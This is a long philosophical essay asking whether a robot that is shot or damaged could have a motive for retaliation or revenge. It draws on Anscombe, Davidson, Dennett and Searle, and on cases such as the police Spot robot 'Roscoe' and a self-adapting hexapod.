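# Can a robot that has been shot or damaged have a motive for retaliation?

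## Intentions, motives and revenge, and what it takes to ascribe them to a machine

A motive is what a person acts from or for, such as greed, gratitude, revenge or a wish to be left alone. People routinely explain one another's actions by motives, and they do the same with animals, companies and machines. Philosophers of action study what it is to do something for a reason, and philosophers of mind study what a thing must be like to have beliefs and wishes. Both fields bear on whether a robot could have a motive for harming someone, a question that arises most sharply when that person has harmed the robot first.

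In the simplest case, a man shoots a robot, and the robot turns and strikes him. Did the robot strike him because he shot it, in the same sense that a person might?

A robot can hit someone because it was shot, even if it has no motive. If the bullet cuts a cable and the arm swings round, the shot caused the blow. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Jeff Speaks (2004) compares asking why a leaf fell off a tree with asking why a man left his wife. The two questions have the same grammar, but only in the husband's case do we want someone's reasons. A robot has something in common with both the leaf and the husband. Its arm moves because current flows through motors, but an engineer may also have built it to detect attackers, store their faces and choose among several responses. It would then no longer sound absurd to say that the robot had its reasons.

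### Goals, intentions and motives

A goal is easier to ascribe to a machine than an intention or a motive, because the machine's behaviour only has to tend to bring about and maintain some state of affairs. Datteri (2026) points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that one can say a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a certain temperature range without implying that the thermostat desires it.

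Intention requires more. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, counted an action as intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully reply "I didn't know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk the body sometimes gives when falling asleep. Having no reason does not by itself stop the question from applying. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, cites her comparison with asking how much money is in someone's pocket, to which "None" is a valid answer.

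The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Michael Thompson's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man but unintentionally strikes his father with the same blow. Suppose a bullet knocks a legged robot sideways, it throws out an arm to stay upright, and the arm hits the man with the gun. We can reasonably say that the robot threw out its arm to keep its balance. But if nothing in the robot registered the man, we can explain why it struck him only by physical causes, as we would explain the movement of leaves.

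Motive is a wider notion than intention. In an example of Anscombe's, a man pumps poisoned water to a house, intending to poison the people inside. His motive might be a further aim, such as an inheritance, or it might be something the household did to his family ten years ago, which the poisoning could not bring about.

### Retaliation, deterrence, self-defence, revenge

Retaliation is harm done to an agent in response to harm that agent did, whatever the reason for it. For example, a man retaliates if his neighbour punches him in the face and he punches back. If he does it so that the neighbour will not try it again, it is deterrence, a word that also covers the mere threat of harm. If he does it to stop a second punch that is already coming, it is self-defence, which means harming an attacker to stop an attack that is under way or about to happen. Self-defence need not be retaliation,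 since a person can strike before the attacker has done any harm. If he punches back because of the first punch itself, and would do so even if the neighbour posed no further threat, it is revenge.

An act is revenge if the past harm is itself a reason for it, even if the avenger also wants to achieve something by it. The desire for revenge may well have spread among people because it deters harm, but a particular avenger may have a different reason for acting.

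Moral philosophers have written a great deal about retributive punishment but, as Rosebury observes in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, rather little about private revenge. The most useful analysis for this question is by Stainton (2006), who sets morality aside in *Revenge* and considers only what revenge is. He identifies four elements: an agent, a recipient, a harm that the agent believes the recipient did to him, and a harm that the agent intends in return. The agent must be able to form intentions, have reasons and suffer harm, none of which a rock can do. The agent must also be aware of the harm, or it could not be his reason for acting, and must hold the recipient responsible for it. Someone who knows that C did the damage but goes after B because B is closer is venting his anger rather than taking revenge.

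Stainton also explains why retaliation alone is not revenge. His example is "tit for tat", a policy in repeated games of cooperating with those who cooperate and hurting those who do not. A player who follows it harms people because they harmed him, but he does so to get the best long-run result. According to Stainton, a player who follows the policy for that reason is not seeking revenge even if he feels aggrieved at every betrayal and looks forward to the betrayer's suffering. His anger accompanies the retaliation but is not his reason for it.

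Stainton argues that an agent taking revenge must seek it as revenge, and so must have the concept, much as nobody can bid three no trump at bridge without knowing what such a bid is. He admits that this answer is odd. On his view, frogs and fish cannot take revenge, and neither, strictly speaking, can nations, unless they have concepts. Rosebury, in *Respect for just revenge*, does not require the avenger to have the concept. He defines private revenge as deliberate injury to another person out of resentment of an injury that person did to the avenger, or to someone on whose behalf the avenger resents it.

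The two definitions have nearly opposite implications for machines. Hardly any robot has the concept of revenge, but a program trained on human writing can define the word and discuss *Hamlet*, so Stainton's condition may be easiest to meet for the machines with the least that anyone could injure. Resentment looks hard for every machine. Both definitions require that the agent see the past injury as an injury and that it be his reason for the injury he does in return, and this shared requirement is more workable.

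### Is the reason a cause?

In sections 12 to 14 of her book, Anscombe classes revenge, gratitude, remorse and pity as backward-looking motives, because the reason for acting is something that has already happened or is already the case ("I killed him because he killed my brother"). She distinguishes these from forward-looking motives, which name a further end, and from motives-in-general, or interpretative motives, which put the action in a certain light ("He did it out of friendship").

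Anscombe argues that when someone kills for revenge, the killing is itself the revenge. This differs from the forward-looking motive of someone who kills to get an inheritance. The inheritance is separate from the killing, and the killer could fail to get it.

A past event can also set off an action without being a reason for it, as when a bang makes someone jump. Anscombe calls this a mental cause: whatever the agent saw, heard, felt or pictured that led to what he did. On her account, revenge differs from jumping at a bang because it involves good and harm. The avenger has to think of the past act as bad and of his own act as doing harm. If he is avenging his brother's killing and learns that his brother is alive, he must give up his plan or find another reason for it. If he has already acted, the most he can say is "I thought he had killed him". But someone who jumped at a bang still jumped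 because of it, even if he learns that it was only a door.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), argued that this leaves something out, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the man in the earlier example has resented his neighbour for years over a dead dog, and one morning shoves him while hurrying for a bus. The grudge gives him a reason to shove the neighbour, but he may not have done it because of the grudge. Davidson could see nothing for that "because" to mean except that the reason caused the action. On his view, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. Explaining an action by a reason is then a "species of ordinary causal explanation", as quoted by Singh.

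A well-known difficulty for Davidson's view is that the right attitude can cause the right result in the wrong way. Stainton, adapting an example of the American philosopher John Searle, imagines a man bent on killing his uncle. Distracted by his plans, he drives badly and kills a pedestrian he hadn't noticed, who turns out to be the uncle. His wish for revenge caused his uncle's death, but the death was an accident and not an act of revenge. Davidson's followers therefore say that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", but that phrase has proved hard to spell out. Singh takes the difficulty as support for Anscombe, for whom a reason makes sense of an action from the agent's own point of view and is not a separate event that causes it.

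Readers disagree about whether Anscombe thought reasons could be causes. Singh takes her to hold that reasons are not causes of any kind. Speaks thinks people wrongly attribute this view to her. On his reading, she claims only that some reasons are not *mental* causes, in her narrow sense of things that pass through the mind, and she leaves room for one thing to be both a reason and a cause. Her own table of contents is evidence against his reading, at least for motives, since its entry for section 12 ends "A motive is not a cause at all". But in the entry for section 15 she concedes that the distinction between reasons and causes is not always sharp, and her example is putting something down because somebody said to, which is uncomfortably close to how robots do most things.

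### What the two views would ask us to find in a robot

To apply Davidson's view, an investigator would have to look inside the robot for a state that represents the man's having harmed it and something that favours harming him for that. These would also have to cause the blow in the right way. This is easier to test in a robot than in a person, because an engineer can copy the software, delete the record of the shot and run the scene again. If the arm still swings, the record had no effect on the blow and cannot have been the reason for it. If the arm stays still, that is evidence of a motive but not proof, because the record could have caused the blow in the wrong way, as in the uncle case. For instance, storing the record might have slowed the routine that keeps the arm clear of bystanders.

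Anscombe would have us look at how the blow fits with the rest of what the robot does and, if it can talk, with what it says. The robot would have to know what it was doing without watching itself. A robot that learns from its own camera footage that it has hit somebody is like a patient Speaks describes, who sees in a mirror that a physiotherapy machine is moving her arm. The robot would also have to treat the shot as bad and the blow as harm to the man. Its reason should also be open to correction. If it is preparing to hit the man because of the shot, and then learns that the gun fired blanks and the dent was there last week, it should no longer have that reason to hit him.

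Speech is probably not essential here, since Anscombe devotes part of a later section to intention in animals. It also can't settle much about motive. Stainton describes a teacher whose students have signed a letter of protest against her. She gives them low marks and tells herself that this will make them work harder, when in fact she is taking revenge. If a person's sincere account of her own motive can be wrong, a robot's account deserves even less trust, particularly if the software that composes its sentences is not connected to the software that moved its arm.

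### Dennett's chess program

Both views start from agents who plainly have beliefs and wants, but it is doubtful whether a robot has either. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this question in terms of prediction, using a chess-playing computer as his example in "Intentional Systems" (1971).

One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from what Dennett called the physical stance, using the voltages and the laws of physics to work out what every circuit will do, but the calculation would take longer than a lifetime. From the design stance, one ignores the circuits and follows the steps of the program, assuming that the machine runs as its designers intended. A human player can't do this with a strong program either, so she falls back on the intentional stance. She treats the machine as wanting to win and as knowing the rules and the position, and predicts that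 it will make the best move available. Datteri quotes the general method: decide to treat the object "as a rational agent", work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. An intentional system is anything whose behavior this method reliably predicts.

Each step up takes less work but adds a risk of error. The design stance fails when the machine breaks, and one then has to return to the physics. This matters for a robot that has been shot, because it may no longer be doing anything that its designers or its own plans provided for.

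The chess program also shows how an observer can ascribe a motive that isn't needed to explain the behavior. Suppose the opponent takes the program's knight with her bishop, and the program takes the bishop. A wish to win is enough to predict the recapture, though a spectator might say that the machine wanted revenge for its knight. The wish to win also predicts that the program will leave the bishop alone when taking it would lose the queen, whereas a wish for revenge wrongly predicts a capture.

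In "True Believers" (1981) Dennett went further, arguing that for anything, including a person, to have beliefs is just for the intentional stance to predict its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. For blame, he also required beliefs about beliefs. He did not count a lectern as a believer, because although one can say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we could already predict that it would stay put.

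### Searle's lawn and Dennett's patterns

Searle thought that Dennett had confused intentionality with as-if intentionality. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared the thirst of a person who wants water with the "thirst" of a lawn that needs watering. The person's thirst is intentional in the philosophers' sense of being *about* something, in this case water. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle did not consider a weak or early form of intentionality. Calling a lawn thirsty is a harmless figure of speech that ascribes no mental state to it. He argued that if being convenient to describe this way were enough to have a mind, everything would have one, since we can describe water running downhill as trying to get to the bottom.

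Dennett had published his best answer to this kind of objection the year before, in "Real Patterns" (1991). It uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which takes place on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Every other square goes off or stays off, and there are no other rules. A certain shape of five squares, called the glider, moves across the grid. Anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a hundred ticks (twenty-five squares further along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way) without calculating the state of any square. One can build a working computer out of such shapes, and Dennett imagined one that played chess. An observer who saw it as a chess player could predict in seconds what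 it would do, with occasional mistakes, while one who saw only squares would miss no fact about any square but would need an enormous calculation.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, even if that description gets a few points wrong. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. They exist whether or not anyone notices them, and an observer who misses them will also miss predictions. Datteri presents Dennett as an instrumentalist, who holds that the observer treats the system *as if* it had beliefs, and quotes an early remark in which Dennett calls them "idealised fictions". But Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" is better read as an attempt to explain how a useful idealisation can still be about something that exists.

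I doubt that this would have moved Searle, who could accept everything said about compression and still hold that the pattern means something only to the people who read it. But he and Dennett would agree about the shot robot if saying "it wants revenge" gave us no new predictions. Dennett would then have no ground for ascribing the motive, and Searle never thought there was one. They would disagree only if the ascription did give us new predictions that proved correct.

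A single blow is hardly a pattern by Dennett's definition, because nothing describes it more briefly than "it struck him". Revenge, self-defence and a severed cable explain it about equally well. Deciding between these explanations requires seeing more of the robot's behaviour, in different circumstances, or looking inside the robot.

### Whether an avenger has to be rational

Dennett's recipe predicts that the system will do the rational thing, and revenge is a persistent problem for that prediction. Suppose a robot has got safely away from the man with the gun, then goes back to hit him, running down its battery and risking another bullet. Dennett doesn't help us decide whether that is the most rational action open to it. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say", he wrote, in a passage that Datteri quotes.

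Datteri argues that an observer can ascribe rationality to a machine without ascribing mental states to it, and vice versa. His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that heads for the kitchen when its battery runs low. An observer may work out the best behaviour for a machine with that job in that flat, and expect the robot to behave that way, without crediting it with any beliefs. Another observer may credit it with a belief that the docking station is in the kitchen and a desire to recharge, and connect these to its movements by a simple rule: if it desires to recharge and believes that the station is in room X, it turns towards room X. The prediction does not depend on the rule being rational. Datteri suggests that this might count as a "mentalistic design stance", between two of Dennett's three stances. He also suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that ordinary people may well take this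 stance towards robots.

We need not show that revenge is rational before ascribing a wish for it to a robot that goes back to attack the man who damaged it. A rule that runs from "believes that this man damaged it" to "seeks him out and strikes him" would be enough. But this also makes the wish too easy to ascribe. Datteri notes that if a robot vacuum cleaner turns away from the kitchen, we can still treat it as rational by supposing it believes there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. In the same way, we can make sense of any blow by adding a desire for revenge after the event. An added desire explains something only if we can also use it to predict what the robot will do next.

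In a 2007 study that Datteri reviews, Terada and colleagues described the three stances to participants and let them choose one for a motorised wheelchair. Participants preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to events around it, but not when it moved in a fixed periodic routine. Datteri objects that such studies do not establish whether people also expect the machine to act rationally, so they provide little evidence of what people think it will do. They do suggest that people ascribe intentions to a machine readily, and many onlookers may do so when a robot reacts to a shot by turning round.

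### Six questions

These authors' requirements can be put as six questions about a particular machine. Nobody has published the questions as a test. Even if a machine passed all six, Stainton would not count its retaliation as revenge if the machine lacked the concept of revenge, and neither would Searle if its states were about something only because we interpret them that way.

1. *Does the machine treat the damage as bad for it and as done by someone?* This is Anscombe's condition that the avenger sees the past act as a harm. A fault code for a dead motor falls well short, because it puts no one behind the fault.

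2. *Does it keep a record of who did it?* The record can be thin. Stainton allows revenge on "whoever burned down my house". Davidson's view adds that the record must do some work, so that deleting it would change what the machine does.

3. *Is the response aimed at that one?* If the robot strikes whoever stands nearest, it is at best venting, and more probably flailing.

4. *Does it find other means when the first is blocked?* A reflex has one route. If the man steps behind a door and the robot goes round by the window, a description in terms of what it is after begins to save us some work.

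5. *Does it respond when nothing is to be gained later?* A blow that comes only while the man is still shooting, or only where it might discourage him or others, is self-defence or deterrence. The answer needs care, because a programmer can write a rule to strike back regardless, and the rule may have been put there to deter.

6. *Does "it wants revenge" predict anything that the description of its design does not predict as easily?* If the program contains the line "on impact, swing arm towards source", the line tells us all that the motive would, and the motive is in the position of the lectern's wish to stay where it is.

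## Robots that are shot or broken and carry on

In March 2024 a man in Massachusetts knocked over a police robot. It got up, climbed the stairs behind him and stopped only when he shot it. The robot never touched him, so it did not retaliate. But police and reporters credited it with loyalty and persistence, and its maker has published enough about the machine to show what produced most of its movements.

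### The shooting of Roscoe

Police had come to the house, in the Hyannis part of Barnstable, early on 6 March because the man was holding his mother at knifepoint. The Barnstable Police Department (2024) reported that officers got the family out through a window and that the man later began firing at a SWAT team's armoured vehicle. At noon, three troopers from the State Police bomb squad arrived with two tracked robots and Roscoe, a four-legged Spot robot from Boston Dynamics that weighs about 32 kilograms. *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (Massachusetts State Police, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

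Trooper John Ragosa steered Roscoe by remote control through the two upper floors, found nobody, and took it down to the basement. He had checked a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with a rifle. The man eventually knocked the robot over and started up the stairs. Ragosa got Roscoe back on its feet with its self-righting function and walked it up the stairs after him. The man, apparently surprised to see it, knocked it down again and raised his rifle. The troopers then lost contact with the robot and later found out that he had shot it three times.

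The two police forces gave different accounts of how the incident ended. The State Police said the man surrendered shortly after the SWAT team put tear gas into the house. The Barnstable police said he stayed inside after the gas and came out only when the team brought up an armoured vehicle with a demolition tool. The Barnstable police also called the robot "partially disabled", while the State Police found it inoperable. Neither difference affects the account of what happened on the stairs, which comes mainly from the State Police.

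### What the trooper did and what the software did

Ragosa chose where Roscoe went. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, says the operator uses a tablet that resembles a video-game controller and shows live video from the robot's cameras. Spot can do some jobs by itself, such as looking for gas leaks, but it relies on people like Ragosa for decisions.

Ragosa also chose when Roscoe got up. An edition of Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* that predates the 2024 software describes self-righting as a command. The operator holds down "Stand" on the tablet, then selects "Self-right". The robot rolls over by moving its legs, stops, and sits until the operator tells it to stand. With this design, Roscoe would have stayed on the floor if Ragosa had put the tablet down after the first fall.

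The robot's own software controlled its leg movements. An operator sets the direction with a joystick, and the software selects where each foot should land. As Boston Dynamics explains in *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot's controller calculates dozens of possible step sequences in less than a millisecond and predicts how each would turn out, given the position of the body and the ground around it. It scores them all and carries out the highest-scoring one. The company later added a neural network, trained in more than a million simulations, that was rewarded for following steering commands without falling or bumping into things.

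A shove tilts the robot, so the next round of predictions starts from that tilt, and a step that catches the fall will tend to score best. This is probably why the man needed more than one attempt to knock Roscoe over. Recovering its balance was the closest the robot came to resisting him, and the calculation would have been the same if it had slipped on a wet floor.

Boston Dynamics does not explain in the guide how the self-righting roll works. Some commercial robots replay joint movements that engineers have tuned by hand, according to *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019). A newer approach is to let the robot learn the movement. Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019), in *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for ANYmal, a dog-sized robot with twelve motorised joints, and its software works in a short cycle:

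1. Sensors measure which way gravity pulls relative to the body, how fast the body is turning, and the angle and speed of every joint.
2. A small neural network reads these measurements and picks one of three others, which handle rolling upright, standing up and walking.
3. The chosen network sets a target angle for each of the twelve joints, and the motors push towards those angles.
4. The sensors take new measurements and the cycle starts again.

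To train the network for rolling upright, Lee and colleagues repeatedly dropped a simulated ANYmal from half a metre with its joints at random angles. The network was trained to minimise a set of penalties, and the one that counted most was for orientation. This penalty is the length of (0, 0, −1) − *g*, where *g* is a unit vector in the direction of gravity, as measured from the robot's body. It is zero when the robot is upright and two when it is on its back. Smaller penalties discouraged hard knocks, slipping and collisions between the robot's own limbs. The real ANYmal could then get up from any position in under five seconds, and it succeeded in more than 97 per cent of over a hundred trials.

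Researchers still use much the same method. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) trained a wheeled four-legged robot from 100,000 poses it had landed in after a fall, and counted a recovery as successful when exactly four feet touched the ground and the body was stable. Neither project gave the robot any information about who or what had knocked it down.

### "It was determined to go on"

Someone watching from the top of the stairs might have said that Roscoe was determined to go on, which correctly predicts that the robot will get up after the first fall and climb the stairs. A description of its design predicts the same if we add what Ragosa, the trooper, wanted and knew. He was trying to find the man and keep him in view, and he knew which way the man had gone. The intentional stance works very well in this scene when we apply it to Ragosa.

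The two descriptions imply different behavior if the radio link fails. A determined pursuer would keep climbing. According to its user guide, Spot sits down after three seconds without a signal and turns off its motors after eight. A robot that sits down on a staircase could easily fall, so Boston Dynamics changed this in version 3.1 of the software. A robot that loses contact on the stairs now leaves them before it sits, generally by going down unless it has already reached the top, according to Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*. Operators can also turn on a feature, described in Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, that makes a robot walk back the way it came after losing contact.

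So if the man had broken only the radio, a Spot with this software would normally have turned back down the stairs, away from him, and sat down. He might well have thought that he had frightened it. The shooting didn't show which prediction was right, because the bullets disabled the whole robot. Even without any damage, Ragosa could have made the robot turn away from the man at any time by moving his thumb.

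### Taking bullets

The State Police presented Roscoe as a hero in their own headline, which described the robot taking bullets for "his" human partners. Quartz joked that a member of the bomb squad had "taken bullets for the team", then explained that the officer was a robot. IoT World Today, in *Boston Dynamics Robot Dog Shot in Police Standoff*, described the robot without irony as "protecting its human partners".

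Taking a bullet for someone means putting yourself in its path for that person's sake, but Roscoe was in the path because Ragosa had driven it there. Ragosa was more careful in Caplin News' *Massachusetts police robot dog prevents casualties*, where he said the robot "took the rounds that could have been meant for somebody else". That may well be true, but a steel door could also take rounds meant for somebody else without acting for anyone's sake.

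Other reports differed on the trooper's role. CBS News, in *Wounded Boston Dynamics robot may have saved "real dog" or officer* (2024), wrote that Roscoe used its self-righting function "to get back up and follow him". This wording leaves out Ragosa and describes the robot as if it had a purpose of its own. ABC6, in *Robot dog played large role in capturing Massachusetts standoff suspect*, wrote that a trooper returned the robot to its feet. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Kelly that she was wary of the "affectionate framing" of calling such a machine a dog, because it gets the public used to what is really police equipment.

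### A robot that finds a new way to walk

Other robots keep going after damage without an operator telling them how. The best-known example is a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015). Earlier robots usually had to diagnose what had broken and then choose a repair plan that an engineer had written in advance. Cully and colleagues wanted a robot that could cope with unforeseen damage without diagnosing it.

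Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, does most of its computation before the robot is damaged. The hexapod has 18 motors, and 36 numbers specify how its joints swing. Searching through all the combinations on a damaged robot would take far too long, so the researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground. They allowed each share to take one of five values from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, types of gait.

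A computer then looked for the fastest gait of each type on a simulated, undamaged robot. It began with random gaits and stored each one under its type. Then it repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed it slightly at random and simulated the result. If the new gait was faster than the one stored under its type, the computer replaced the old gait with the new one. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks, the computer had a map of about 13,000 gaits and the expected speed of each.

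When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait that looks fastest on the map and measures its speed with a depth camera. The result changes what it expects from similar gaits too. After one trial, and ignoring errors of measurement, the rule is:

expected speed of a gait = its speed on the map + similarity × (measured speed of the gait tried − that gait's speed on the map)

The similarity is 1 for the gait that the robot has just tried and close to 0 for a very different one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the map predicted 0.30 metres per second and the robot managed only 0.05. The robot then predicts that a gait with a similarity of 0.8 will be 0.20 metres per second slower than the map's figure, and it hardly changes its predictions for very different gaits. One bad result can therefore rule out many similar gaits that rely on a broken leg.

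After several trials the robot has to combine all the results, and it does so with a statistical model called a Gaussian process:

μ(x) = P(x) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**m** − **p**)

μ(x) is the robot's current prediction of the speed of gait x, and P(x) is the speed on the map. The list **m** holds the speeds the robot has measured, and **p** holds the map's speeds for the same gaits. The list **k** gives the similarity of x to each gait already tried. The table **K** gives the similarity of those gaits to one another, so that two trials of nearly the same gait do not count as independent evidence. It also includes an allowance for measurement error. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The robot next tries the gait with the best combination of predicted speed and uncertainty, which stops it from testing endless small variations of one gait. It stops when it has found a gait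 that reaches more than 90 per cent of the highest speed it currently predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran this 40 times in each of six conditions and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds are medians in metres per second.

| Condition of the hexapod | Standard gait | Gait it found |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
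| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds, though the slowest runs took over two minutes. The researchers also had a robotic arm with eight joints drop a ball into a bin, and broke the arm in 14 ways, for instance by jamming a joint at 45 degrees. The arm usually took under 30 seconds to find a way to do the task.

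The intentional stance is useful here. Anyone who treats the robot as wanting to walk fast can predict, without doing the mathematics, that it will try something quite different if leaning on its back legs doesn't work. They can also predict that it will do this for kinds of damage its designers never listed.

### Whether the damage is bad for the robot

The hexapod built by Cully and colleagues maximises speed and does not minimise anything like pain. It does not represent the loss of a leg. It detects that some gaits are slower than its map predicted, and in one run it settled on a gait that made little use of the missing leg. Cully and colleagues nevertheless compare it to an injured animal, which learns "which limp minimizes pain". A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), also introduces the method by describing animals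 that look for the "least painful" gait.

The researchers also used the same method to help the robot adapt to slopes. The software handles both a missing leg and a steep hill as a difference between expected and measured speed. Speed matters only because the researchers chose it. If they had scored the robot on how still it could stand, losing a leg or two might not have lowered its score.

An older robot came closer to representing its injury. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described it in "Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling" (2006), which much of this research builds on. Their four-legged robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and worked out what body shape would produce those readings. It then used this self-model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot revised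 it and found another gait. Cully and colleagues object that methods like this one, which depend on self-diagnosis, fail when the diagnosis is wrong. But the diagnosis is relevant to the question of motive, because something in the robot now represents the fact that its leg is shorter than it was.

In "Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves" (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson had a robot build such a model from short videos of itself. The robot learned the shape and movement of its body, then used that knowledge to notice damage and adjust to it.

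In 2025 a team in Hong Kong published "A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception". Gentle pressure on this skin sends signals to the robot's central processor. Pressure above a set threshold sends a signal straight to the motors, which pull the limb away, much as a person's hand jerks back from a hot stove before the person feels anything. The skin can also detect cuts.

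Physiologists distinguish pain, which is an unpleasant experience, from nociception, which is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. The skin imitates nociception, so "pain" is a generous word for it. If a robot with such a skin jerked its arm away from a knife and hit the man holding it, the cut would cause the blow in the way that a bang makes someone jump, but it would not be the robot's reason for hitting him.

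Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a more radical change in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). They observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals they are. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and other internal conditions within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis. Damasio has long argued that feelings are how an animal's mind registers how well this is going. Man and Damasio suggest building robots whose overriding goal is likewise to keep themselves intact. The robots would have soft bodies, which are easy to damage but can carry sensors throughout. The two argue that such a machine might have an equivalent of feelings and begin to care about what it does.

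The proposal does answer the complaint about the hexapod's score, because it shows how something could be bad for a machine without anyone choosing a score. A cold room is not bad for a thermostat, even though the thermostat regulates the room's temperature. But if a machine's own circuits fail in the cold, and everything else it does depends on staying warm enough, then the cold is bad for it in much the way that drought is bad for a tree.

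But nobody supposes that the tree minds, and regulating a variable does not by itself amount to feeling harm. Spot already does a little of what Man and Damasio ask for. It can warn its operator that the battery is overheating, and it sits down and powers off when the charge gets too low. Few people would say that a low battery hurts it. Adding more sensors and variables, and ranking survival above every other task, would make the regulation more like an animal's. Whether the robot would then feel anything depends on whether feeling is just sufficiently rich regulation, which is the point in dispute. Searle would say that the robot had only as-if needs, like the thirsty lawn.

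Revenge may not depend on whether the robot can feel pain. People avenge thefts, insults and the burning of empty houses, none of which need cause bodily pain. A machine that felt nothing might conceivably meet Anscombe's condition of seeing the past act as a harm, though it could hardly meet Rosebury's condition of resenting it. A homeostatic robot would still lack a motive for revenge, because its need to survive gives it reasons that concern the future. It would have reason to get away from the man with the rifle, and perhaps to disable him if it couldn't. Once it was safe, its need to survive would be a reason to leave him alone.

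### The six questions

*Is the damage bad for the machine, and done by someone?* Spot registers damage as a fault. Boston Dynamics' *Faults* describes a system fault as an error code and a message, and a behaviour fault as an ID, a cause and a note of whether someone can clear it. These entries tell the operator what has gone wrong, but not who did it. The hexapod detects only that it is moving more slowly than expected. A robot with a self-model or an electronic skin can represent an injury to its body, but it would represent a fall and an assault in the same way.

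*Does it keep a record of who did it?* Roscoe's cameras showed the man to Ragosa. If the troopers saved the video, it might be important at a trial, but deleting it would not have changed any of the robot's steps. The hexapod does keep a record that affects what it does next, but that record contains gaits and speeds, not who damaged it.

*Is the response aimed at whoever caused the damage?* Roscoe went after the man because Ragosa directed it toward him. The hexapod's response involves only its own legs and the floor.

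*Does it find other means when the first is blocked?* The hexapod does, and it adapts to a broken leg better than many people would. Roscoe could find a new foothold by itself, but it needed Ragosa to find another way to reach the man.

*Does it respond when it has nothing to gain later?* The hexapod makes each trial to improve its later walking, and it stops trying once it walks well enough. Spot sits down when it is left without its operator.

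Assuming that either robot wanted revenge predicts its behaviour less accurately than looking at its design. If they had wanted revenge, Roscoe would have kept climbing after the radio failed, and the hexapod would have limped towards whoever took its leg. The hexapod shows that a damaged machine can pursue a goal persistently and inventively without having any attitude to the person who damaged it.

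An engineer could add the missing parts to either robot without much difficulty: software that links a blow to the nearest person, a memory for that person's face, and a rule for what to do when the robot sees that face again.

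## Machines built to turn on whoever attacks them

A machine needs only two light sensors, two motors and a switch to charge at whoever has just kicked it, with no memory for faces. The Italian neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described nearly all of this design in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about simple carts that people are tempted to call cowardly, aggressive or loving because of how they move.

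### Two wires, crossed or uncrossed

The carts in Braitenberg's chapter on fear and aggression each have two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, with a separate motor for each wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it makes a motor run. In one cart, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. If a lamp is ahead and to the right, the right sensor gets more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swings left, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light gets dimmer. In the other cart, the wires cross, so the right sensor drives the left wheel. This cart swings right until it faces the lamp, then speeds up until it hits the lamp.

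Braitenberg suggested that we tend to see a cart that turns away from a lamp as a coward and one that charges at it as aggressive (Smart, 2020, *Planet Braitenberg*). He wrote that the aggressive cart hits lamps "as if it wanted to destroy them".

To calculate the turn, suppose the crossed cart's wheels are 0.2 metres apart, and a lamp on the right makes the left wheel run at 0.4 metres per second and the right wheel at 0.2.

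turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) ÷ distance between the wheels = (0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = −1 radian per second

A radian is about 57 degrees, and the minus sign means the cart turns clockwise, towards the lamp. At that rate it would make a quarter turn in about 1.6 seconds, while moving forward at 0.3 metres per second, the average of the two wheel speeds. In practice the turn gets gentler as the cart comes to face the lamp, because both sensors then receive nearly the same light. If we uncross the wires, the two wheel speeds swap, so the result is +1 and the cart turns away from the lamp just as fast.

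If the lamp is exactly ahead, each cart's two sensors receive the same light, so neither cart turns. The "coward" drives straight into the lamp. Someone who had seen the wiring would predict this correctly, unlike someone who thought the cart was afraid.

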